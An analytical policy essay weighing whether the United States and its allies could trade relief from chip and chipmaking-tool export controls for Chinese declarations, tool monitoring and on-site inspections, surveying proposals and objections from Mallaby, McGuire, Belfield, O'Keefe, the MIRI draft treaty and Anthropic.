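# Trading Relief from Chip Export Controls for Inspection Access in China

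## What each side would give in the exchange

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI), and it has since restricted access to the memory those chips need. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan also restrict China's access to chipmaking machines. Washington and its allies could loosen some of these restrictions if China declared its AI chips and chipmaking machines, let outsiders record what the machines do, and admitted inspectors to its chip factories (fabs), data centres and warehouses. Here, "relief" means any such loosening, whether through a licence, a higher performance threshold, a removed listing or permission to service a machine. "Verification access" means what the inspecting party gets to see.

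Few published proposals spell out this swap. The draft treaty that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* comes close. It allows sales of AI chips and chipmaking machines to member states, which must accept monitoring of their chips, and bans sales to everyone else. Its drafters see this difference as a reason to join. But the treaty is meant to halt advanced AI worldwide. In a bargain with China over the existing controls, negotiators would have to consider each item separately, and the items differ considerably.

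### The goods under control

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of multiplications at once, which is most of what training or running an AI model involves. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, grades these chips by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, which researchers commonly use as a unit of computing power, has a TPP of just under 16,000.

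Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the processor in the same package. Without HBM, the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. The Bureau of Industry and Security placed export controls on HBM in December 2024 through its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Two or three companies dominate world production of HBM. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), some experts regard HBM as a key chokepoint on China's ability to make its own advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend series.

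Lithography scanners print circuit patterns on silicon wafers with light. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Fabs can still make advanced chips on the better of the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines by exposing the same layer several times, and SMIC, China's biggest chipmaker, uses DUV machines to make Huawei's AI processors. The method is slow and wasteful. *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, a December 2026 analysis in Hindustan Times, cites insiders' estimate that about 40 per cent of the chips on such a wafer work, compared with the usual 80 per cent. It also cites an estimate that Chinese fabs own at least 340 DUV machines, more than double the number at the end of 2023.

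A fab needs many other tools, including etchers to carve the pattern, deposition machines to lay down thin films, and metrology equipment to measure the result. Applied Materials in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan are among the large suppliers. Some of these tools work equally well for old and new kinds of chip, so restricting them to limit AI chips also affects the production of chips for cars and washing machines.

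All of this machinery depends on spare parts, software and visiting engineers. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) estimates that Chinese fabs' yields would degrade within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. Software keys, the codes that unlock or renew a program or machine, fall under the same US control as whatever they unlock.

The newest item is remote access to chips outside China. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in, say, Malaysia and train a model on chips it could not legally import. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. BIS changed course in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim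 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that chips now need a licence if they are bound for a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. TechCrunch calculates that this equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers chips already installed if their owner later starts renting them out in this way.

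### Which government controls what

BIS uses a list of controlled goods and the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which exporters may not ship without a licence. It also uses "foreign direct product" rules to control non-American products such as Dutch scanners and Taiwanese chips. These rules claim jurisdiction over goods made abroad with US technology, software or tools.

The December 2024 rule shows how far US export controls can reach. It covers certain chipmaking machines made outside the United States if US technology went into them directly, or if they merely contain a chip from a plant that has US equipment. BIS presumes that practically every chip plant has at least one US tool, so it tells exporters to treat even a single integrated circuit in a machine as a warning sign that the rule applies, and almost any modern chipmaking machine contains one.

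BIS does not apply the claim to every country. Its rule largely exempts machines shipped from a list of countries whose governments have the authority to control them, and for the most advanced machines it also exempts countries with equivalent controls. In practice, then, the Dutch government licenses ASML's exports. It has kept EUV machines from China since 2019 and top-end DUV machines since 2023. Japan also negotiated terms with Washington on chipmaking tools. Gaps remain between American and allied controls. In testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, McGuire (2025) urged wider use of US extraterritorial rules to close them, while the Dutch foreign ministry has called the extraterritorial parts of a pending US bill unacceptable.

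South Korea matters mainly because it is home to Samsung and SK Hynix, which make HBM and also run memory plants in China. The 2024 rule extended US controls to South Korean firms operating in China, and in September 2025 BIS withdrew the two companies' standing authorisation to receive US equipment at their Chinese plants, effective at the end of that year. Taiwan is home to TSMC, which fabricates around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. US rules apply to such foundries through the tools they use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that under the November 2026 rule, foundries and packaging firms need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless the designer has approved or authorised status, and that designers based in Taiwan are among those that can qualify as authorised.

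No single government can therefore grant all the relief. Washington can release Nvidia's chips by itself and has most of the say over HBM, through export rules that apply beyond its borders, but it cannot clear the sale of an ASML scanner without a Dutch licence.

### Registries, tool monitoring and inspection

A registry is an up-to-date, declared list of AI chips or chipmaking tools, with the serial number, owner and location of each. Chinese firms or ministries would fill it in. Who else holds a copy would have to be negotiated, and there are at least two models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a technical body that coordinates verification under a council led by the United States and China, while each of the two also checks the other independently. A simpler arrangement would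 send the list directly to the governments that grant the relief.

A registry contains only what the declaring party chose to enter, but inspectors can check it against the machines they find. Once the registry exists, an undeclared scanner on a fab floor is a violation in itself, and nobody has to prove what the machine was for.

Tool monitoring means continuously recording what a chipmaking machine does, using sensors, cameras, seals or the machine's own logs. The notes to the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggest starting with HBM production, the fabrication of processor dies and every later step (packaging, testing, server assembly), along with key inputs such as EUV machines. Monitoring several steps is sensible because the records from any one step are incomplete. A scanner's log can show how many wafers passed through it but not how many chips on them worked,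 so the same log could mean twice as many working chips at a yield of 80 per cent as at 40. A wafer count alone also can't distinguish AI processors from smartphone chips, which can be made on the same production line. The finished chips are easy to tell apart because AI chips have a great deal of HBM and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Packaging plants, where processors and memory are joined, therefore look like the best place to count AI chips, and fab logs can be used to check whether that count is plausible.

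Those same logs would be worth a lot to a competitor. Yields and process settings are among a chipmaker's most closely guarded secrets, and Scher and Abecassis's team list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their own plan. A large part of China's concession would therefore lie in who holds the data and how much of it leaves the building.

On-site inspection puts foreign or international inspectors inside fabs, data centres or warehouses. Inspections can be routine, following a schedule, or challenge inspections, at a place the inspecting side picks because it suspects something. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors counting the chips in data centres and setting up security cameras, chiefly to make sure that declared chips do not leave. This could begin at once. The high-tech substitute, chips that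 prove their location by how quickly they respond to a network of servers, probably needs better protection against tampering first. In a fab, inspectors would presumably follow a similar routine, matching serial numbers to the registry, checking the seals, collecting the logs and asking about any discrepancies.

Inspectors cannot visit a site they don't know about, so Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips from the factory onwards rather than search for secret data centres. These may be hard to detect, and many modest sites can increasingly work together over a network as a single large one.

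BIS already has a narrower tool in the end-use check, a visit to confirm that a licensed good is where the buyer said it would be and is being used as declared. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS has had difficulty inspecting licensed end users in China. Even if every visit went smoothly, the checks would cover only goods imported under licence, which excludes Huawei processors made in Chinese fabs.

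### Why the access is wanted

The demand for access comes mainly from people who want to limit the size of AI training runs. Scher, Abecassis and their co-authors would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, or FLOP (single arithmetic steps), and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Enforcing such a limit requires an accurate count of chips. An H100 can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps half that in use, so a run of 10²⁴ takes about two billion chip-seconds. A thousand H100s would finish it in 23 days, while sixteen, the largest cluster the proposal would allow outside monitored sites, would need about four years. A thousand chips fit in 125 ordinary eight-chip servers, so a count that missed that many servers would miss enough chips for a violation.

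The sum itself is simple:

chips in the country = chips at the start + chips made + chips brought in − chips scrapped or sent out

For years outsiders could estimate most of China's stock of AI chips and chipmaking tools without entering the country, because the chips came from Nvidia and AMD and the tools came from a handful of firms whose order books friendly governments could consult. Chinese suppliers are now replacing foreign ones, faster in chips than in tools. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese suppliers will take nearly 80 per cent of China's AI server market in 2026, with the foreign share falling to 21 per cent from 34 per cent the year before. In chipmaking tools, the broker Bernstein estimates that local firms' share of sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to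 over a quarter in 2026. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* attributes part of the push for self-reliance to the controls.

Foreign sales records now cover only about a fifth of new AI servers, though still most new chipmaking tools by value. Inspectors could check a tool registry drawn up today against the delivery records of ASML, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron. With each year that Chinese toolmakers gain market share, inspectors would have to rely more on China's word and their own observations.

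### Relief, from smallest to largest

The forms of relief make a rough ladder.

1. Servicing permission: parts, software and engineers for machines China already owns. ASML still services its DUV machines there. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would end that, so relief on this rung could be as little as a promise to leave things alone. Service engineers also see the machines they repair, which makes this the one concession that might bring some access with it.

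2. Older chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The limits are a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has sold of that product for use in the United States, and an independent US laboratory must test samples. Washington has thus begun to hand out this relief already, for money: the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) records that the permission announced in December 2025 came in exchange for payment to the US government.

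3. Current chips, meaning those above these limits, such as Nvidia's B200. BIS still presumes denial.

4. HBM, which would let Chinese firms complete more processors of their own design. Beijing was reportedly pressing for this in 2025.

5. DUV tools: licences for the top-end scanners under Dutch restriction since 2023.

6. EUV tools. ASML has never shipped one to China.

Remote use of chips abroad belongs somewhere near the second and third rungs, with the difference that the hardware stays outside China.

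The ranking depends on how long each concession stays useful. A chip is useful for a few years, while a lithography scanner makes chips for many, so the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presumes approval for chip sales between members but not for sales of chipmaking machines. Quantity can change the ranking. A million current chips would help China's AI developers more than a token allotment of HBM, so a negotiator would have to weigh each concession by volume as well as by type.

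### Where opinion divides

It is less clear than it was whether China still wants relief from the controls. Former Biden administration officials have said that at talks on AI safety in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials tied progress to the unwinding of the controls. Neither government's account of Xi Jinping's September 2026 summit in Washington mentioned them, and the US trade representative said his side had excluded the controls that concern national security from negotiation. Beijing has meanwhile capped its own companies' purchases of the H200. It may no longer value relief enough to trade inspection access for it. Or it may have stopped asking for what it does not expect to get, in which case HBM or lithography machines would still interest it a great deal.

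People who think China would take the offer disagree about whether China could rely on it, given that US policy on these chips reversed so often in 2025 and 2026 and that some of the goods are Dutch. The obvious precedent is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which exchanged relief from sanctions for inspections. Every chip or scanner released would also add to the computing power that inspectors have to account for, and that computing power may stay in China after they leave. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls make verification easier because they keep AI chips in fewer countries.

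China's leaders treat chips as a matter of national security and want an industry that foreigners cannot shut down. It is unclear whether they would let foreign inspectors read the logs in SMIC's fabs, and what level of relief from export controls they would want in return.

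## The case for trading relief for inspection

As a series of premises, the argument for the trade goes like this:

- China wants things that the controls withhold, so the controls are leverage.
- The leverage shrinks as Chinese firms learn to do without foreign chips and machines.
- Inspection inside China has no other obvious price.
- Washington and its allies should therefore offer relief for inspection while relief is still worth something to Beijing.

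No single author makes the whole argument. Some would trade relief for rules on AI models but say little about inspectors. Others describe inspection in detail but treat chips as one benefit of joining an international regime. The argument depends on how badly China wants relief, how fast the leverage is shrinking, and whether China would admit inspectors for some other reason. These are factual questions, though the last is hard to test without negotiating. The argument also requires a value judgement that knowing what China has is worth more to the United States than slowing China down.

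### Relief for rules on AI models

Sebastian Mallaby, a financial journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the chip controls in a Washington Post essay in January 2023. He thought they might keep China from building frontier AI. In 2026 he argued in the New York Times that the controls had failed and that the two governments should negotiate a safety agreement. He told The Wire China in May that China was about six months behind. He accepts that the controls slow China a bit, but he isn't sure what the United States gains from so short a lead. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, he added that putting AI to work quickly may matter more than having a model that is three to six months ahead.

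Mallaby worries most about criminals and terrorists. Leading Chinese models have open weights, so anyone can download them, remove the safeguards and run them where nobody can switch them off. When hackers in Mexico used Claude and ChatGPT in an attack, Anthropic and OpenAI could cut the hackers off. Nobody could cut off users of an open-weight equivalent of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities that was new when Mallaby spoke.

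In the deal he describes, both governments would review models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and neither would allow open weights. He thinks other countries would have to go along because none has an independent supply of AI technology. To get China to sign, Washington could offer to loosen or remove the chip controls as a "sweetener". He doesn't say which chips the offer would cover or whether it would include chipmaking tools.

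Mallaby specifies almost nothing about inspection. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which has inspectors, but he doesn't say what AI inspectors would examine. His own deal could partly work without them, because anyone can check online whether a Chinese lab has published its weights. Inspectors become necessary when an agreement limits things that happen in private, such as the size of a training run or the number of chips in a building. Mallaby would leave the US-China rivalry mainly to deterrence, perhaps with some bilateral limits on the arms race, and only those limits would require counting chips. If Washington followed his proposal as it stands, it would trade the chip controls for a promise about releasing models and might have little left to offer for access to SMIC's fabs.

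Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, raised a different objection with him. People can recognise a nuclear weapon, but AI has both good and bad uses, and treaty drafters would struggle to define the unacceptable ones. A limit on hardware avoids some of this difficulty because an inspector can count chips without judging how anyone intends to use them.

Mallaby's evidence that China might be interested comes from an eight-day book tour of four cities, where he had about thirty conversations on AI. People kept raising safety before he did. But most of them were academics or worked for companies, and his Chinese translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything except accelerating. The trip is therefore decent evidence that educated people in China discuss these risks, but weak evidence that the state would sign an agreement. Mallaby says he is not at all certain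 of getting a deal, but he is certain it would be a mistake not to try.

### Chips as a benefit of membership

Three more detailed proposals make access to chips depend on joining an international body. They differ most over where China would stand.

O'Keefe (2024) modelled the scheme in *Chips for Peace* on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Member states would regulate their most capable AI systems, share the benefits with poorer members and together keep chips and cloud computing from countries that refused the rules. Experts from a central organisation would carry out inspections or evaluations, and members would also assess one another. A state that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing its chip supply. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, because they contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain.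 O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join. He also warns against benefits, such as computing power, that a member could collect before defecting.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes two institutions. An International AI Agency would set safety standards and check that states follow them, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear materials. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Verification would start with a chip registry, which would need reports from just six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). Random audits along the supply chain would follow. Data centre inspections are a long-term goal, and Belfield would limit them to the largest clusters,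 perhaps to randomly chosen racks, so that owners could protect their trade secrets.

Belfield expects that China would probably be left out of such an agency, given the hostility between the two powers, China's objections to the chip controls and American fears of espionage. But a country that came into compliance could ask the members to reconsider. In 2024, he saw the existing controls as simply cutting China off from advanced chips, whereas his agreement would at least offer "a path for loosening this restriction if assurances can be verified". Access to chips would give China a reason to take that path, but it would be joining late, in an agency whose rules its rivals had written. Belfield concedes that critics could call the arrangement unfair, as they do the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

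The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would make China a founder. They want to halt progress towards AI that outdoes humans at every mental task, which they fear could cause human extinction. The United States and China would be the only initial members of the executive council, which could act only when both agreed. Either could also veto decisions by the technical body that runs the inspections.

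The inspections go far beyond anything O'Keefe or Belfield describes. Within 120 days, each member would hand over a register of every cluster larger than sixteen H100s, with locations, quantities and serial numbers where available, and would update it at least every 90 days. Anyone planning to move AI chips would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval, and inspectors could watch the move. The technical body would coordinate monitoring of chip production, and production would stop wherever monitoring proved unworkable. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors representing both countries would have to be present at the data centre and approve the run in writing before it started. All of these requirements would also apply in the United States.

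Members would get easier trade in return. As in the treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the technical body would presume approval for chip sales between members but not for tool sales. The executive council would have to approve each tool sale by consensus, weighing the risk that the buyer would divert the machine or withdraw from the agreement. Washington would keep a veto over every scanner bound for China. Read literally, the rule would also give Beijing a veto over every scanner bound for an American fab, since it covers sales within and between member states and China sits on the council. That would be a larger concession than most items on the ladder of relief. The draft requires monitoring of HBM fabrication but doesn't make clear which of the two sales rules, if either, would cover memory sold by itself.

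Taiwan, as the home of TSMC, would need a special arrangement. It already admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the agency, and the drafters suggest something similar for chips.

China could use its new chips to run existing models and for approved training, but not to train anything above 10²⁴ FLOP. This limit lowers the risk to the United States of selling the chips, and presumably also their value to China. The drafters acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead in AI. In their plan, relief and inspection are both parts of a halt that each government would accept out of fear, not really a trade of one for the other, and the drafters say that as of mid-2025 neither government was worried enough. Negotiators could adopt the rule on chip sales without the halt, but Chinese firms could then train frontier models on the chips, and inspectors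 could report only how many chips there were.

### How much leverage, and for how long

There is reasonable evidence that the controls have provided leverage. Even the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which rejects any "chips for safety" deal, accepts that China's delegation went to Geneva in 2024 wanting the controls lifted. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that Chinese AI companies all complain of too little computing power. He takes this as a reason to keep the controls, but it also suggests relief would be worth something to China.

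Mallaby's position implies that the controls barely hold China back, but China may still be willing to make concessions to be rid of them, because they could hurt it a good deal without helping the United States much. He says they have deeply disrupted some of China's most important companies, and he finds it hard to see how Beijing could view them as anything but aggression.

None of these authors states the conditions for a deal, but they are simple. China must gain more from relief than it loses by admitting inspectors, and the United States must gain more from inspection than it loses by granting relief. Suppose the United States loses as much from relief as China gains, which is an assumption that favours opponents of a trade. Let that amount be 10, in arbitrary units. If China loses 6 by admitting inspectors and the United States gains 15 from inspection, China comes out 4 ahead and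 the United States 5 ahead. If Mallaby is right and the United States loses only 3 from relief, inspection has to be worth just over 3 to it for the trade to make sense.

Whether the trade is worthwhile therefore depends largely on what Washington wants inspection for. Someone who believes the world needs a cap on training runs will value an accurate count of Chinese chips very highly. The United States already has satellites and spies, so someone whose main aim is to stay ahead of China will find the extra information useful but not worth letting China buy many B200s.

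The premise that leverage is shrinking has mixed support. In 2024, Belfield thought Chinese suppliers were years if not decades away from making the country self-sufficient in chips, but TrendForce expects them to have most of the country's AI server market in 2026. That forecast is about sales, though, and the controls caused some of the shift by keeping better foreign chips out. McGuire argues that Huawei's chips are falling further behind Nvidia's. Both could be true if Chinese firms are filling their servers with domestic chips that are increasingly inferior to the ones they can't buy. In that case, relief on chips might be gaining value, and Washington would have less reason to hurry. Belfield also notes that advanced chips go out of date too quickly to stockpile, so foreign suppliers can withhold something new with each generation, as long as their chips stay better.

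A stronger reason for haste is that inspection becomes harder with delay. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that improved algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a model that takes 10,000 H100s to train today would take about 370 in three years:

10,000 ÷ 3³ ≈ 370

The drafters think intelligence services can probably find a data centre of 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A three-year delay could therefore turn a site that spies can probably find into one they could well miss. This argument doesn't depend on how well Huawei does. It also applies after an agreement begins, which is why the drafters want to restrict research into better algorithms. A simpler swap of chips for inspection would not restrict that research, so the inspectors' job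 would keep getting harder.

### Whether inspection has another price

The premise that China would admit inspectors only in return for relief has the least evidence. Inspectors made hundreds of on-site visits in the first few years of START I, the nuclear arms treaty between Washington and Moscow that took effect in 1994, and each side gained access mainly by granting it to the other. Washington could likewise offer to open American data centres. A shared fear might also be enough to persuade China. McGuire cites the locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. The Americans quietly cooperated with Moscow on these during the Cold War because neither side wanted a stolen bomb to go off.

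But Moscow took a long time to accept inspectors. Belfield recalls that Soviet objections to on-site inspection obstructed arms control, and that the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and other intelligence instead. Satellites can detect a large data centre but can't show the serial numbers of the chips inside. If China's attitude resembles the early Soviet one, an offer of reciprocal visits may not be enough, and relief would give Beijing another reason to agree.

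Mallaby answered a version of this objection in an interview with The Wire China. The interviewer suggested that talks might be unnecessary if Chinese labs were already moving towards restricting their best models. Mallaby replied that China might restrict a dangerous model at home and still be content to see open-weight copies spread abroad, where they would disrupt Western networks. China is even less likely to accept inspection on its own initiative, because concern about safety gives its government a reason to watch its own labs but little reason to let foreigners count Huawei's processors.

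Rivals have struck limited bargains before without ending their rivalry, which also helps the case. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* notes that American and Soviet firms competed to sell nuclear power technology to developing countries while their governments signed arms control agreements. Unlike those agreements, however, a chip deal would require one side to sell the other the technology in dispute.

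### Relief inside an agreement, never before it

Supporters of the trade can still favor keeping the controls for now. Mallaby says he would not give them up unilaterally and that talks could begin while they are in place. If Washington loosens them first, China will have the chips and no reason to admit inspectors. By this logic, the January 2026 rule on the H200 was a mistake even if the chips do little harm, because the US government took money for a concession it might have exchanged for inspection access.

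Belfield applies the same principle by making compliance a condition of buying chips, and the MIRI draft does so by having the technical body authorise and track every sale. Chips sold this way would also be the easiest to count, since the seller could give inspectors the serial numbers. Inspectors would have to take less of China's stock on trust if Chinese firms bought Nvidia chips instead of Huawei's, but if firms bought them in addition to Huawei's, China's total stock would just grow. Beijing's cap on H200 purchases suggests that it would not let imports displace domestic chips on a large scale.

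Mallaby and McGuire both want the controls to stay for now, but they disagree about whether Washington should ever offer to ease them in negotiations. They might also disagree about new controls. A tougher control would give American negotiators one more thing to concede later. But Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, argued in a post quoted by Domino Theory that a strategy of sharper denial would make technical talks on safety harder. The effect would depend largely on timing, because Beijing might bargain over a restriction announced long before the talks but walk out over one announced during them.

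## The case for keeping and tightening the controls

Chris McGuire, Mallaby's opponent in the podcast debate, agrees that the United States will eventually need an AI agreement with China but thinks loosening the controls is the wrong way to get one. Before he joined the Biden White House, McGuire was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. In articles published in May and September 2026, he argues in detail for tightening the controls first and negotiating later. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, goes further and says the controls should not be negotiable, which would rule out a trade permanently and not just for now.

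### Pressure first, agreement later

McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, shares Mallaby's worry that a terrorist group could use an AI model to make a biological weapon. He says this could threaten both countries and that preventing it will take cooperation in the long run. But he thinks the Chinese government worries far more about falling behind. In May he put the gap at eight months and said Beijing believed it could close it. He argues that Beijing therefore enters safety talks to get technology, as when its delegation complained about the chip controls in Geneva in 2024. As long as Beijing hopes to catch up and doesn't fear American reprisals, he argues, it won't accept serious limits on its AI and would probably break any it did accept. He also says such an agreement would be impossible to verify, but doesn't explain why.

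He sees three ways for Washington to change Beijing's mind. It could loosen the controls and let China catch up, leave policy unchanged and wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis, or tighten the controls as far as possible while talking to China only about safety.

McGuire rejects the first because the United States would be relying on China's goodwill twice, once to keep the agreement and again not to turn its better AI against American interests. The second has a historical precedent. He says American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance before the Cuban missile crisis, then signed the Hotline Agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty within nine months of it. But a government that waits for a similar shock is gambling on a disaster.

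As McGuire describes it, the first option includes no inspectors, so it isn't quite the trade considered here. Inspectors could check whether China was keeping an agreement on chips or training runs, so Washington would rely less on China's goodwill. But they could do nothing about how China used the AI it was allowed to have, so even very good inspection wouldn't answer that half of his objection.

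That leaves the third option, which McGuire calls "maximum pressure". Chinese companies can buy some US chips, smuggle others, rent more abroad and use American tools to make their own. He estimates that if Washington closed all these routes, the US lead could grow to 18 or 24 months. China's leaders would then fear American AI enough to want even an agreement that restrained it only modestly. They would have to accept limits on their own AI in return, and would probably respect them because the United States, with much better AI, could catch and punish cheating.

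The difference between eight months and 24 is larger than it sounds. McGuire says the capability of AI models, which he describes as the most powerful hacking weapons ever made, doubles every four months. Taken literally, that gives the leader's models the following advantage:

- 8 months ahead: 2² = 4 times as capable
- 18 months ahead: 2^4.5 ≈ 23 times
- 24 months ahead: 2⁶ = 64 times

These figures are only illustrative because "capability" is such a vague quantity, but they help explain why he calls the longer lead an eternity. The longer lead is also his answer to Mallaby's point that putting AI to work quickly may matter more than a few months' head start. He said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that no advantage in deployment could make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months.

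McGuire doesn't show how he arrives at 18 to 24 months, and the present lead is uncertain. He put it at six months to a year in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, which he published during Xi's September visit to Washington. A lead can also grow only so fast. If Chinese AI stopped improving, the lead would lengthen by one month every month, so it would take ten months to go from eight months to 18, and 16 months to reach 24. If Chinese labs improved at half the American pace, those times would double to 20 and 32 months. A pressure campaign that began in mid-2026 and worked well might therefore get China to negotiate in 2028 or 2029.

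There would be no inspections in the meantime. If algorithms improve along the MIRI drafters' trend, then after 20 months a secret training site could do the same work with about a sixth of the chips.

### The Soviet precedent

In his September article, McGuire turns to the history of arms control for support. Most US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties that limited strategic weapons, such as START and New START, were made when the two sides were roughly equal, and they preserved that balance. He finds no case in which the weaker side accepted limits on a vital technology before concluding that it was losing.

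McGuire's best example is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Under it, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. The treaty did not limit sea- and air-launched missiles, in which the United States was ahead. McGuire argues that Mikhail Gorbachev accepted these terms because he had decided that the Soviet Union could not afford to continue the arms race.

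The INF Treaty was also the first major arms control treaty to rely on binding, intrusive verification. It is therefore the best evidence that pressure can produce this kind of access, which Washington got without selling Moscow any technology. Still, it is a single case, and Gorbachev was an unusual Soviet leader, so it's hard to know how much pressure contributed. McGuire's list could also support the opposite policy. If most treaties were reached at parity, Washington could let China catch up and then negotiate with an equal. McGuire may be right to want to preserve the American lead, but his reason is what he expects a stronger China to do with its AI, and the treaties are not evidence about that.

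His history also concerns agreements that limit weapons, which require more than a plain swap of chips for inspection. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* warns that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists. A plain swap doesn't need that shared interest, because China could go on building as much AI as it liked, provided it let inspectors count the chips. The precedents may therefore understate the swap's chances, though a count without a limit is also less useful to Washington.

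### What the lead is for

Anthropic supports much the same policy, partly for safety reasons. Its *2028* (2026) describes one future in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and another in which Chinese labs are only a few months behind. Anthropic argues that in a close race, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of losing. A long lead, it argues, would give democracies time to settle the rules and give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. Anthropic also thinks safety talks go best when the United States is far ahead.

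To reach that goal, the memo recommends that governments stop chip smuggling, close off overseas data centres and tighten the controls on chipmaking tools. It also recommends action against "distillation attacks", in which Chinese labs open thousands of fraudulent accounts with American AI companies and train their own models on the answers.

Anthropic argues that Chinese labs take fewer precautions, citing a count in which only three of 13 leading labs had published any safety evaluations. It also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These are good reasons to worry about Chinese models, but they don't show that a longer American lead would make anyone's models safer. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in holding back its Chinese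 competitors. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, isn't convinced that a large lead is safer. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he cites a theoretical study of AI races in which adding competitors increases the danger in some conditions and reduces it in others.

Using the lead to allow time for testing also conflicts with using it to put pressure on Beijing. Developers who slow down to test their models use up their lead, and a one-year lead allows at most one year of delay. McGuire's argument requires the lead to stay intact, because the fear of it would bring Beijing to negotiate.

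The United States could slow its own AI development while continuing to hold China back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for a worldwide slowdown that would require China's cooperation, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). He also wanted to keep the restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking tools. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* explains that, in this camp's view, the United States can pace itself only if something also slows China. But if the controls are what slows China, Washington can't trade them for China's cooperation.

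### Never, or not yet

Sullivan told The Wire China in 2025 that strong controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation". The Trump administration had just lifted its ban on selling China the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, in return for a 15 per cent share of the revenue. Sullivan thinks frontier AI will bring military and intelligence advantages that the United States should never surrender. He may not have had inspection in mind, but his reasoning would apply to it too, because China would gain those advantages whatever it offered in return for the chips.

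Dodge and Hochberg (2026) distrust Beijing and take an equally hard line on agreements. They argue that Beijing wants international controls on AI because it intends to cheat. In their view, American law would make US companies comply, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies didn't. McGuire, by contrast, thinks Beijing is deeply sceptical of arms control, so between them they treat both Chinese interest in agreements and Chinese reluctance as evidence of bad faith. If Dodge and Hochberg are right, a Chinese promise is worth very little. This is a stronger objection to Mallaby's deal on releasing models than to a deal that admits inspectors before any chips are delivered, because inspection is meant for parties who can't rely on each other's courts.

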